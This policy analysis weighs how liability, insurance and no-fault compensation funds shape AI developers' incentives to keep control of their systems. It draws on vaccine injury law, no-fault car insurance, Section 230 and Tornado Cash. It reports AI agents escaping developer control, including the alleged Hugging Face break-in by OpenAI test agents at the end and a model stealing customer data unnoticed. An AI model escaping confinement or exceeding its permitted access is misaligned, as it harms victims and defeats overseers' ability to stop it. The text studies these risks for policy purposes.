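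Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI. Before the standard American exclusions for generative AI arrived in January 2026, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. Such a mistake is possible because copies of a model share its faults, whereas rust in one station's tank does not spread to the next station.

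Other firms have begun to offer AI insurance. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began to sell cover for AI tools that perform worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance only for those that pass. Cover for the largest developers is still modest. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true amount was much lower.

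Chatbot errors are frequent enough to count, but experience rating would be nearly useless for the risk that an agent escapes its developer's control and does serious damage. If one developer has a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident each year and another has a 5% chance, the first has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the second has a 60% chance. An insurer that began with no idea which was which, and then saw ten clean years from one of them, would be only 60% sure that it was the safer one, and by then that developer would have replaced its models many times.

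Insurers once knew little about the risks of underground tanks too. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* sorts risks by how well insurers know the chance and size of a loss, and puts underground tanks alongside earthquakes in the category where both are least known. A few years later, several companies were quoting prices for tank insurance. They could do this because engineers knew that bare steel rusts and double walls help, and because leaks were common, with well over a thousand a year in Michigan alone.

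An AI insurer could likewise base its premiums on how an agent is built instead of on its history. It could charge more for an agent with unrestricted internet access, or refuse to cover one whose developer keeps no logs. These are reasonable guesses about what prevents an escape, but nobody has the claims data to tell whether a given control halves the risk or barely changes it. If developers had to share records of near misses, like the incidents California alleges at OpenAI, insurers could learn from them without waiting for a disaster. For now, an insurer that offered a large discount for a particular safeguard would be guessing, and developers would have a reason to adopt the safeguard whether or not it worked.

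An exclusion does not necessarily make developers less careful. A rich developer that cannot buy insurance bears the whole loss itself, up to everything it owns, so insurance does not weaken its incentive to avoid a loss. The problem is developers that cannot pay. A law requiring them to insure would close those that insurers turned away, and these firms would soon complain to legislators. The flat-fee tank funds began this way. When private insurance was hard to find, station owners told their state governments that the federal rule would ruin them, and the states gave them insurance that cost the same no matter how poorly they maintained their tanks.

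## No-fault compensation for vaccines and road accidents

Vaccine makers complained about the cost of liability a few years before petrol station owners did, and Congress gave them more help than the station owners got. It created a fund financed by a flat fee and shielded them from most lawsuits. Some American states had already set up no-fault schemes for road accidents.

### Why Congress acted

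In the early 1980s, American parents began to sue over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). It often caused fever and occasionally a seizure, and many parents believed it had left their children with permanent brain damage. DTP makers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s (U.S. Supreme Court, 2011). By the end of 1984, Lederle was the only American company still making the vaccine, according to History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*. Lederle estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

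Much of this liability was probably for harm the vaccine had not caused. Genetic research has since traced many of the cases to a rare form of epilepsy that usually begins in the first year of life, when babies also get their vaccinations. Lawsuits can push a company to improve a harmful product, but a company held liable for harm its product did not cause can only raise its prices or leave the market. Congress feared that more makers would leave and the country would run short of vaccines. In 1986 it passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, and the compensation programme opened two years later.

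### How a claim works

Suppose a woman gets a flu vaccine and can't lift her arm the next morning. If the problem lasts more than six months, she can file a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the vaccine's maker. Medical staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the Secretary's department, review her records, and Justice Department lawyers argue the government's side. One of up to eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the case.

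The special master first looks at the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that lists known injuries for each of 16 vaccines and how soon the symptoms must begin. A shoulder injury qualifies if the pain starts within 48 hours of vaccination. A petitioner who meets the Table's conditions doesn't have to prove the vaccine caused her injury, and the government must pay unless it can show another cause. For any other injury, she must show a medical theory linking it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

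If a petitioner wins, the fund pays for her medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, but never punitive damages. The family of someone who died receives $250,000. The fund can also pay the lawyer of a petitioner who loses, if her claim had a reasonable basis.

She can then accept the award and give up her right to sue the maker, or reject it and go to court. She can also withdraw her petition and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. These rules appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). In court, she can argue that the maker produced a bad batch or gave doctors inadequate warnings. A maker that withheld safety information from the regulator loses some of its legal protection. Makers therefore still have reasons to manufacture carefully and disclose what they know.

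People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had found 13,310 eligible for compensation, dismissed 13,360 and paid about $5.6 billion. A decision takes two to three years on average. About 60% of compensation comes through settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of awards overstates the number of proven injuries. Awards are still rare, at about two per million doses distributed for petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, though HRSA's summary gives the rate as approximately one.

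### A levy that ignores safety

An excise tax pays for the awards. The tax is $0.75 a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. The rate does not depend on how many claims against a maker's vaccine have succeeded.

Suppose a maker sells 10 million doses of a single vaccine each year and could prevent 20 injuries a year by changing the formula. The programme's average award has been about $380,000, so the change would save the fund about $7.6 million a year, but the maker would still pay the same $7.5 million a year in tax.

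Until 1997 the tax varied with the type of vaccine. It was $4.56 for DTP but only $0.06 for the version without the pertussis component, because most claims concerned pertussis. But every maker of DTP paid the same rate, so a maker could not lower its tax by improving its own version. Outsiders would also struggle to compare makers today, because HRSA publishes the number of doses only by type of vaccine, to keep each company's sales confidential.

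The Act lets the fund recover money from vaccine makers by taking over the claims of people it has paid. The fund can succeed only if the person could have won the claim in court. Since 2011, this has ruled out any claim that the maker should have designed a safer vaccine.

### Who presses for a better design?

Hannah Bruesewitz received a DTP vaccine in 1992, when she was six months old, and began having seizures within a day. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after the government had removed her condition from the Table, and lost. They rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle's business, arguing that Lederle could have sold a safer design.

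The Act protects makers from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this provision bars every claim about design. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that the provision lists the precautions a maker must take, and design is not one of them. If design counted, the provision would protect nobody, because almost any side effect could be avoided with a different enough design.

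The majority also relied on the Act's overall structure. Design lawsuits encourage improvements and compensate victims, but the Act does both by other means, through federal agencies and the fund. Makers finance the fund in exchange for avoiding expensive lawsuits. According to the Court's official summary, taxing them while leaving them open to design claims "would hardly coax them back into the market". Five justices joined Scalia. SCOTUSblog expected the decision to end thousands of claims by parents who blamed vaccines for their children's autism.

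Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. She read "unavoidable" as covering only side effects that no feasible design could have prevented, and a maker would have to show this case by case. She also thought the majority had left nobody to press makers to improve their designs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell, but does not require the safest design that science allows. Competition is weak because many vaccines have only one or two makers and official recommendations keep demand high.

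Sotomayor's objection is close to the worry about AI developers, since design covers most of the engineering that makes an AI system controllable. A shield that left developers liable only for faulty copies and missing warnings would remove much of their legal reason to build better controls. The majority's answer depends on agencies pushing for better designs instead, but the task force that the Act created to promote safer childhood vaccines had disbanded in 1998, 13 years before the Court ruled.

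### Did the shield make vaccines less safe?

*Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (DeLong, 2017) compares vaccines licensed after the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits, with those licensed while patients could still sue. In national and state data, the newer vaccines had significantly more adverse events. DeLong used an Oaxaca decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups into a part that measured differences explain and a remainder, and concluded that the difference was due to the change in policy.

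Suppose doctors report 30 adverse events per 100,000 doses of newer vaccines and 18 for older ones. If the patients' ages explain 4 of the 12 extra reports, 8 remain unexplained. The liability shield may be responsible for those 8, but so may anything else the researcher didn't measure.

Several other causes are plausible. The 1986 Act led to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), America's main national record of adverse events. Anyone can send it a report, and a report shows only that something happened after a vaccination. Doctors and patients are more likely to report a problem after an unfamiliar vaccine than after one they have known for decades. Newer vaccines also go to different people. Teenagers, for example, get the HPV vaccine against cervical and other cancers, and they often faint after injections of any kind.

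Suspected vaccine injuries can far outnumber proven ones. According to HRSA, the programme dismissed 75% of the petitions over HPV vaccines filed from 2006 to 2024, but only 14% of those over flu vaccines. A study that counted petitions would therefore make HPV vaccines look much worse than a study that counted proven injuries.

VAERS opened in 1990, after the shield took effect, so it has no record of how the older vaccines performed while their makers faced lawsuits. Researchers can use it to compare old vaccines with new ones, but not to compare the same vaccine before and after the shield.

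DeLong taught economics and finance at Baruch College in New York. In 2011 she reported an association between vaccination and autism across US states, and in 2019 a journal retracted another of her papers, which linked HPV vaccination to fewer pregnancies. Her record is a good reason to wait for somebody else to reproduce her result on the shield, though it does not refute the study. On its own, her comparison is weak evidence that the shield made vaccines less safe.

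### Safer vaccines and a quick withdrawal

Some important vaccines became safer after 1986. In the 1990s, an acellular pertussis vaccine, made from a few purified parts of the bacterium, replaced the pertussis component of DTP. It causes fewer fevers and seizures, although its protection fades sooner. People have filed 3,986 petitions over DTP and 619 over its replacement, DTaP, but the gap overstates the improvement in safety because many of the DTP petitions concerned injuries from before the programme opened. Families rushed to file those petitions before a 1991 deadline.

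The change in polio vaccines is a clearer improvement. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which paralysed about eight to ten Americans a year. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and cannot cause polio. Government advisers recommended a partial switch to the injected vaccine in the late 1990s and a complete one from 2000. The oral vaccine's maker lost its American market to a competitor, a financial loss that few court judgments could have matched.

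Neither change shows that the shield was harmless. Japan had adopted acellular pertussis vaccines in 1981, 15 years before the United States licensed them for babies, and lawsuits might have shortened the delay. But American patients had been able to sue over the oral polio vaccine for decades, and this had not led to a switch. The government had preferred the oral vaccine partly because it was better at stopping the virus from spreading.

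The withdrawal of RotaShield is the best example of regulation and monitoring working under a liability shield. The FDA licensed this vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, in August 1998. In its trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies had developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, but that was too few cases to rule out chance. By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and Wyeth withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at about one in 10,000.

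Before the next two rotavirus vaccines reached the American market, each maker tested its vaccine on more than 60,000 babies. Makers had limited liability and the trials were expensive, but no maker could expect a licence without running them. Regulation therefore gave makers an incentive to test, which liability might otherwise have provided. Reports to VAERS had suggested a problem with RotaShield without proving that the vaccine caused it. Researchers established that it did by comparing vaccinated babies with others, and they now routinely make such comparisons using the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the medical records of millions of patients.

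Serious reactions to routine vaccines occur but are rare. Severe allergic reactions, for example, follow roughly one dose in a million. Large studies, including a Danish study of more than 650,000 children (Hviid et al., 2019), have found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Special masters reached the same conclusion in test cases in 2009 and 2010, after which the programme dismissed thousands of petitions. It remains uncertain whether makers would have designed even safer vaccines if they had faced lawsuits.

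### The programme in 2025 and 2026

On 14 August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, revived the task force on safer childhood vaccines. The director of the National Institutes of Health chairs it, and HHS must send Congress a first report within two years. This restores one of the agency functions that could answer Justice Sotomayor's objection, if the task force identifies feasible improvements and somebody acts on them.

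An executive order of 10 August 2026 told the task force to help plan changes to the childhood vaccination schedule. HHS's *Request for Information* (2026) then asked whether the government should adopt new categories, such as "recommended, but not during infancy", and how it could keep injury compensation predictable if it did. The wording of a recommendation matters because HHS must add a vaccine to the programme within two years of the CDC recommending it for routine use in children or pregnant women. Congress must also extend the tax to the vaccine before the fund can pay claims.

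On 8 October 2026, HHS (2026) announced measures to improve how the government identifies and investigates health problems after vaccination. They include an NIH clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). The payments may uncover reactions that doctors would not otherwise have reported. They will probably also increase the number of reports even if vaccine safety doesn't change, so a later study that treats every report as an injury would wrongly conclude that vaccines had become less safe.

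The Secretary can also change the Injury Table by regulation. HHS added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule to remove them in January 2021 and later rescinded that rule. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that the Secretary may try to add autism, a change opponents could challenge in court. Adding autism would let petitioners win without proving a link to vaccines, which large studies have failed to find. It could drain the fund without giving any maker a reason to design safer vaccines.

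COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate programme for emergency products, which is much closer to outright immunity. By 1 June 2026 the programme had received 14,760 claims, decided 8,004 and compensated 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that HHS is drafting an injury table for these vaccines. A table would make it easier to win a claim for any injury it lists.

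Senator Rand Paul would go further and let people sue vaccine makers without using either programme first. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026) objects that lawsuits once drove companies out of the industry. The maker of a Lyme disease vaccine stopped selling it in 2002, amid lawsuits and falling sales, although the FDA had found no evidence that the vaccine caused the arthritis that plaintiffs reported. If Paul's bill passed, researchers could see whether makers improved their designs once patients could sue again, or sold fewer vaccines instead.

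### No-fault car insurance

Road accidents provide more data than vaccines because states adopted different rules at different times. Ordinarily, an injured person claims compensation from the driver who caused the crash. Under no-fault insurance, which Massachusetts introduced in 1971, each driver's own insurer pays medical bills and some lost wages, whoever was to blame. In return, injured people cannot sue unless their injuries are serious or their costs exceed a threshold.

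*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003), which covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, estimates that no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%. NBER's summary of the same research, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10%. Moral hazard probably explains the increase, and it may also lead people to drive more.

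Insurance itself may have a similar effect. Cohen and Dehejia found more deaths where more drivers were insured. *On the Road Again*, which follows American states from 1982 to 2006, links higher compulsory insurance minimums to higher death rates. The minimums may make some drivers buy more insurance than they would otherwise choose.

Other researchers have found no increase in road deaths from no-fault laws. In 1986, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund used more years of data to re-examine the economist Elisabeth Landes's 1982 estimate that the laws raised deaths, particularly where states restricted lawsuits most. They found no sign of such an effect. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND also found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

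Researchers disagree partly about what would have happened without the laws. Most no-fault states adopted them between 1971 and 1976, when petrol prices soared, people drove less, and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. These changes affected a crowded eastern state differently from a large rural one, so the estimate depends on which states and years a researcher compares and how she adjusts for their differences. Fewer than 20 states adopted no-fault, so a few unusual ones can move the average.

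The laws also differ in how much liability they remove. In most no-fault states, victims of the worst crashes can still sue, so drivers remain liable for the deaths that these studies count. Any effect on deaths has to come from drivers becoming less careful in general. Even then, drivers who cause accidents may still pay higher premiums and may be injured themselves, so the remaining effect could well be small and hard to detect.

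Quebec made a bigger change in 1978, when it abolished lawsuits for road injuries. The economist Rose Anne Devlin estimated that fatal accidents rose by nearly 10%. But the province's new public insurer also charged drivers a flat rate for injury cover, which may have contributed to the rise. In 1992 Quebec began charging drivers more if they had broken traffic laws. Georges Dionne and colleagues later found that this reduced violations by about 15%, which suggests that no-fault compensation need not weaken incentives much if careless people pay more.

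The moral hazard findings are plausible but not conclusive, and they apply only loosely to AI. Drivers who are protected from lawsuits still have to worry about dying in a crash, while most accidents caused by an AI agent would not endanger the people who decide how much to spend on controlling it. Those people are also more likely than drivers to calculate how much a change in liability law would save them. Both differences suggest that AI developers would respond more strongly than drivers to a liability shield.

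### What a fund for AI would need

Self-driving cars fit the model best. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposed replacing injury lawsuits over highly automated cars with a fund financed by manufacturers. Police and insurers already record crashes, and it's usually obvious which car was involved, so a fund could charge each manufacturer according to the injuries its own cars cause. The vaccine levy does not do this.

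No-fault compensation could also cover medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha et al., 2021) lists special no-fault systems among several ways to balance safety and innovation, along with insurance and changes to the standard of care. Many medical AI products already need the FDA's permission before sale, and hospitals keep records of what happened to each patient. A fund for faulty AI readings of chest scans could use both the FDA's process and the hospitals' records.

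General-purpose AI agents lack most of what makes the vaccine programme workable. Developers can release a new model in the United States without a regulator's approval, whereas a vaccine needs approval from the FDA. The makers of RotaShield's successors had to test them on tens of thousands of babies, but after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI itself decided which tests its next model had to pass. A no-fault fund would remove the threat of lawsuits, and nothing comparable to a licence would replace it.

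A vaccine also has a fixed formula, whereas a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. The same version of a model is far more dangerous when it has an administrator's password than when it can only chat, but a flat levy on each copy would be the same for both uses. A levy could instead depend on the agent's permissions, but deployers set many of those and can change them after the developer has paid.

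Nobody has a reliable list of the injuries that AI agents cause, either. The Injury Table works because a vaccine can cause only a few known reactions, which appear within hours or weeks. If an AI fund presumed that an agent was responsible for any unexplained break-in at a company that had recently dealt with one, it would pay for many attacks by human hackers. If it demanded proof that an agent was responsible, victims would need the developer's logs, which they would have a better chance of getting in a lawsuit.

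Monitoring is probably the easiest of these gaps to fill. Congress could require developers and deployers to report serious incidents to a shared database, as doctors and vaccine makers must report certain reactions to VAERS. To calculate incident rates, researchers would also need to know how often people use each agent, just as they need to know how many doses of a vaccine were given. They would still miss incidents that nobody noticed, such as one lab's model stealing customer data, which went undiscovered for three months. Researchers can look for a vaccine's side effects in the medical records of everyone who received it, but they would have no similar list of the companies an escaped agent had reached.

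## When liability depends on who has control

A no-fault fund lowers what a developer pays whether or not the developer can still stop its system. Other rules make a firm liable because it has control, or excuse it because it doesn't, so giving up control may be the cheapest response. In the earlier cost model, a developer that could get a complete shield only by giving up control saved about $19 million by doing so. American law has created a similar incentive for banks, websites and programmers. Some of them explained why they were reducing their control, but we can only guess at the motives of others.

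### Banks and polluted sites

Superfund, the clean-up law behind the *Bestfoods* case, exempts a lender that holds a toxic site as security for a loan and takes no part in managing it. Fleet Factors, a finance company, had lent money to a cloth-printing works in Georgia that failed and left behind asbestos and 700 drums of toxic chemicals. In Fleet's case, a federal appeals court held in 1990 that a lender could lose the exemption without making any decisions about a borrower's waste, if it took part in the borrower's financial management enough to show that it could influence how the borrower treated the waste.

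The judges expected cleaner sites, because lenders would investigate borrowers and insist on proper waste treatment. Many banks cut back their lending instead. In an American Bankers Association survey from the early 1990s, more than 60% of community banks reported turning away borrowers because of possible environmental liability, and nearly half had stopped lending to certain kinds of business. The association wanted Congress to change the law, so its members had a reason to stress the damage, but the banks themselves named liability as their motive.

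The survey shows that banks avoided risky borrowers, but it is much weaker evidence that they kept lending and stopped checking what borrowers did with their waste. Stopping these checks would have been a poor defence under the court's test, because a bank with a right to intervene could influence the borrower even if it never used that right. To avoid liability, the bank would have had to give up the right.

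Congress narrowed the test in 1996. A lender now loses the exemption only if it actually takes part in management, much as *Bestfoods* later required for parent companies. Congress also listed things a lender may do without losing the exemption, including inspecting the site, enforcing the loan's terms and demanding a clean-up. Without that list, a cautious bank would still have had a reason to learn as little as possible.

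A company that rents computers to AI developers is in a position similar to the banks'. It could cut off an escaped agent, but if that ability alone made the company liable, it might turn away risky customers or arrange its service so it could not see what they were running. A rule like the 1996 one would let it monitor customers and shut down a dangerous agent without taking on the developer's liability.

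### The online service that moderated

In October 1994, an anonymous user of the online service Prodigy accused a brokerage called Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and Stratton sued Prodigy for libel. In 1991, a court had found Prodigy's rival CompuServe, which did not review its forums' content, not liable in a similar case. Prodigy, by contrast, advertised itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people who could delete them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for a libel much as a newspaper would be.

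The judge considered the objection that online services would now abandon control. He answered that customers might pay enough for a moderated service to cover the extra risk. That depends on the amounts. If moderation brought in $5 million a year from subscribers and exposed the service to $8 million in damages, the service would do better to stop moderating.

The fear that liability would end moderation was reasonable, but it was mainly a prediction, because Congress reversed the decision nine months later, before anyone could find out how far services would retreat. Prodigy had already stopped reading every message before it appeared, but it said the reason was volume, about 60,000 messages a day.

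The new law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from liability for removing material in good faith. It also stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users write, whether or not the service moderates. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that this protection applied even after a victim had told the service about a false post. Congress had therefore removed the legal penalty for controlling what users post, but also much of the legal reason to do so.

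The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging California's governor to sign a bill on AI liability, argues that social media companies would have taken more care with children if courts had read Section 230 more narrowly. This is an advocate's claim, and the companies do moderate content, partly because advertisers and users want them to. But protecting AI developers equally, whether or not they have control of their systems, would have the same drawback. It would remove the legal advantage of giving up control, but also a legal reason to pay for keeping it.

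### Software that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency deposits so outsiders cannot easily tell whose money comes out. In May 2020 its developers gave up their power to alter the core programs, so nobody can now change them, block a user or switch them off.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law applies to property, and the court reasoned that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

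Giving up control put the programs beyond the reach of that law, but this does not prove that the developers did so for that reason. They gave up control more than two years before the sanctions and presented it as a benefit to depositors, who would no longer have to trust them.

It did not protect the developers either. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court held that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, and that if Pertsev had wanted a way to act against abuse, he should have built one in. He appealed. In August 2025 an American jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two charges that were more serious. Prosecutors had argued that the founders still controlled the website that most people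 used to access the service, and profited from it.

The motive is much clearer with bZeroX, a company that ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders transferred control to an organisation of people who held the platform's tokens. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one founder had told users that when regulators asked the company to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do", because the company would have given everything to the community. The company and its founders paid $250,000 to settle the regulator's case in 2022. The next year, a court ordered the token holders' organisation to pay about $644,000 and to shut down its website.

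So people do sometimes give up control to avoid legal duties. As the founder's remark suggests, giving up control also has an advantage unrelated to damages, because a court or regulator can't order a firm to stop a system that the firm is unable to stop.

Congress has considered protecting blockchain developers who do not control users' assets. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which includes a provision for "non-controlling" developers. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate bill, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, in January 2026. Under both bills, a developer who cannot move users' assets without someone else's consent does not count as a money transmitter, a business that must register with the government and guard against money laundering.

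This is narrower than an exemption for any software its maker cannot stop. It also protects users, since a developer with no access to their money cannot steal it. But the power to seize and return stolen funds could count as control, which gives developers a reason to leave that power out. For an AI agent, the equivalent power would be an emergency shutdown, and a law that uncritically copied the blockchain test could discourage developers from building one.

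### Less personhood for more autonomous systems

The law professor Nadia Banteka sees a similar danger in proposals for AI personhood. Some scholars would give a system more rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous, aware or capable of acting intentionally. If a legislature adopted this approach, a developer could get a better liability shield by making its system more autonomous. American courts, however, have rarely considered autonomy when deciding whether an organisation is a legal person. They look mainly at whether a statute makes it one and whether it can sue and be sued.

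*Legal personhood tort liability part 1* gives the example of a model that operates a robotic arm and injures a factory worker. If the model is a simple tool, its developer may have to pay. If the developer rushed out a more independent model with little testing, that model might count as a legal person, and the worker might have to seek compensation from it instead of the developer.

In her chapter *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), Banteka treats personhood as a matter of degree and proposes reversing the usual scale, so that a more autonomous, aware or intentional system should have fewer rights and obligations as a legal person. The developer of a highly autonomous system would then remain exposed to liability and have more reason to test it. With a similar aim, paragraph 56 of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution would have given trainers more responsibility for more autonomous robots.

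A blog post about the chapter, *Examining Batenka's [sic] Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, applies the inverted scale to a power cut. The developer would be liable if an autonomous model brought down the local grid itself, but not if a chatbot told a user how to do it and the user did. The post endorses both results because developers could release simpler models without unreasonable risk.

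Keeping a developer liable for an autonomous agent is easier to defend than shielding the developer when a simpler model causes harm, and the first does not require the second. Ordinary law gives neither system personhood, and a court can still find that the simpler model's developer was careless, or that the user was mostly to blame. A shield for simpler systems would also lead developers to make their products look simple, for example by having a person click "approve" before every step.

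Autonomy is also an imperfect measure of controllability. An agent may work alone for a week while its developer monitors every action and can stop it within seconds. A computer worm may be a few pages of code that cannot plan, yet nobody can call it back once it starts copying itself between machines. Banteka's scale would be harder on the agent's developer than on the worm's author, even though only the author has given up control. A rule meant to preserve control should depend directly on whether somebody could stop the system.

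The blog post's main objection is about whether developers would be liable forever for everything done by systems that nobody can restrain any longer. The developer might be bankrupt, dead or unknown, or might itself be an AI system. Another concern in the post is that such a system could take more risks because its developer would pay for any damage.

The concern that developer liability would give the system itself less reason to avoid harm seems overstated. A system with no assets has nothing to lose in court, whoever else is liable, so making the developer pay removes no threat to it. The concern is stronger if the alternative is to give the system money it could forfeit, but an unrestrained system might refuse to pay.

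Permanent liability poses a more serious problem. Suppose an escaped system does $50 million of damage a year and its developer is worth $400 million. The developer can pay for eight years, after which the victims get nothing. The threat of further damages also cannot make the developer stop a system it can no longer control. The threat can influence the developer only before release, when it can still decide to keep a means of shutting the system down. This is a reason to keep the liability, but also to require insurance or other security before release.

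The post also objects that Banteka's approach treats personhood purely as a question of who pays. If some AI systems can suffer, they might deserve protection regardless of how autonomous they are. The law could protect them without shifting any liability, just as it already forbids cruelty to dogs while making their owners pay for bites.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, deals with the autonomy defence more directly. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) reproduces the full text.

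The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity. Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent wrecks a supplier's network. The wholesaler cannot escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that a power failure caused the damage, that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, or that the supplier had neglected its own security.

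The Senate added these exceptions late in the bill's passage. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that the bill could amount to strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a May analysis, answered that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared losing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate then amended the bill to protect that evidence. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, this ended the opposition, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

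The amendment made the law clearer but also weaker than some supporters had wanted. The Assembly analysis quotes an earlier committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly lets them present evidence on foreseeability. Defendants can no longer argue that the agent acted alone, but they can argue that no careful developer would have expected its actions, and may use much the same evidence.

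That argument will not always succeed. Courts deciding negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a victim need not show that anyone foresaw the exact sequence of events. A developer might know that agents try to leave a test network even if it cannot predict which weakness an agent would use.

Foreseeability does give developers a reason to test less. Thorough testing reveals more ways an agent could go wrong, and a victim's lawyer can use the results to show that the developer knew of the risks. A court can reduce this problem by also asking what a careful developer would have tested for, so that a developer can't use its own failure to test as an excuse.

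The last exception would matter more if AI systems became legal persons. A jury can now divide the blame among people and companies, but it can't assign a share to a model, which is property. In California, a defendant pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own fault. If a model were a legal person and a jury found it 60% to blame for $1 million of pain and suffering, the victim might have to collect $600,000 from the model. Personhood could therefore bring back much of the defence that AB 316 removed, unless the legislature changed the law.

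AB 316 probably changes developers' incentives only a little for now, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which the defence it bars had succeeded. Its value is mainly preventive, because developers cannot expect a more autonomous system to give them a better excuse, though they might still make a similar argument in other words.

### A chatbot and an escaped agent

Both California committees cited Air Canada as an example of the defence. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount later. The airline then refused him the discount because its policy required him to apply before flying. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

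The tribunal held that Air Canada's chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. In the passage of the decision that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the tribunal member says the airline's argument amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity". Many accounts, including one that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, attribute that phrase to Air Canada, but the airline may never have claimed that its chatbot was a person.

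The case is a weak test of the autonomy defence. The sum was small, the decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada could have corrected or removed the chatbot at any time. California's suit against OpenAI will be a harder test, because OpenAI says it tried to confine the systems that caused the damage.

The California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. It alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls while removing safeguards from the models it tested, missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told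 it.

The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames both the attack and the loss of control on OpenAI's decision to run dangerous models in a flawed test environment. If the court agrees, the agents' autonomy will count against OpenAI instead of helping its defence.

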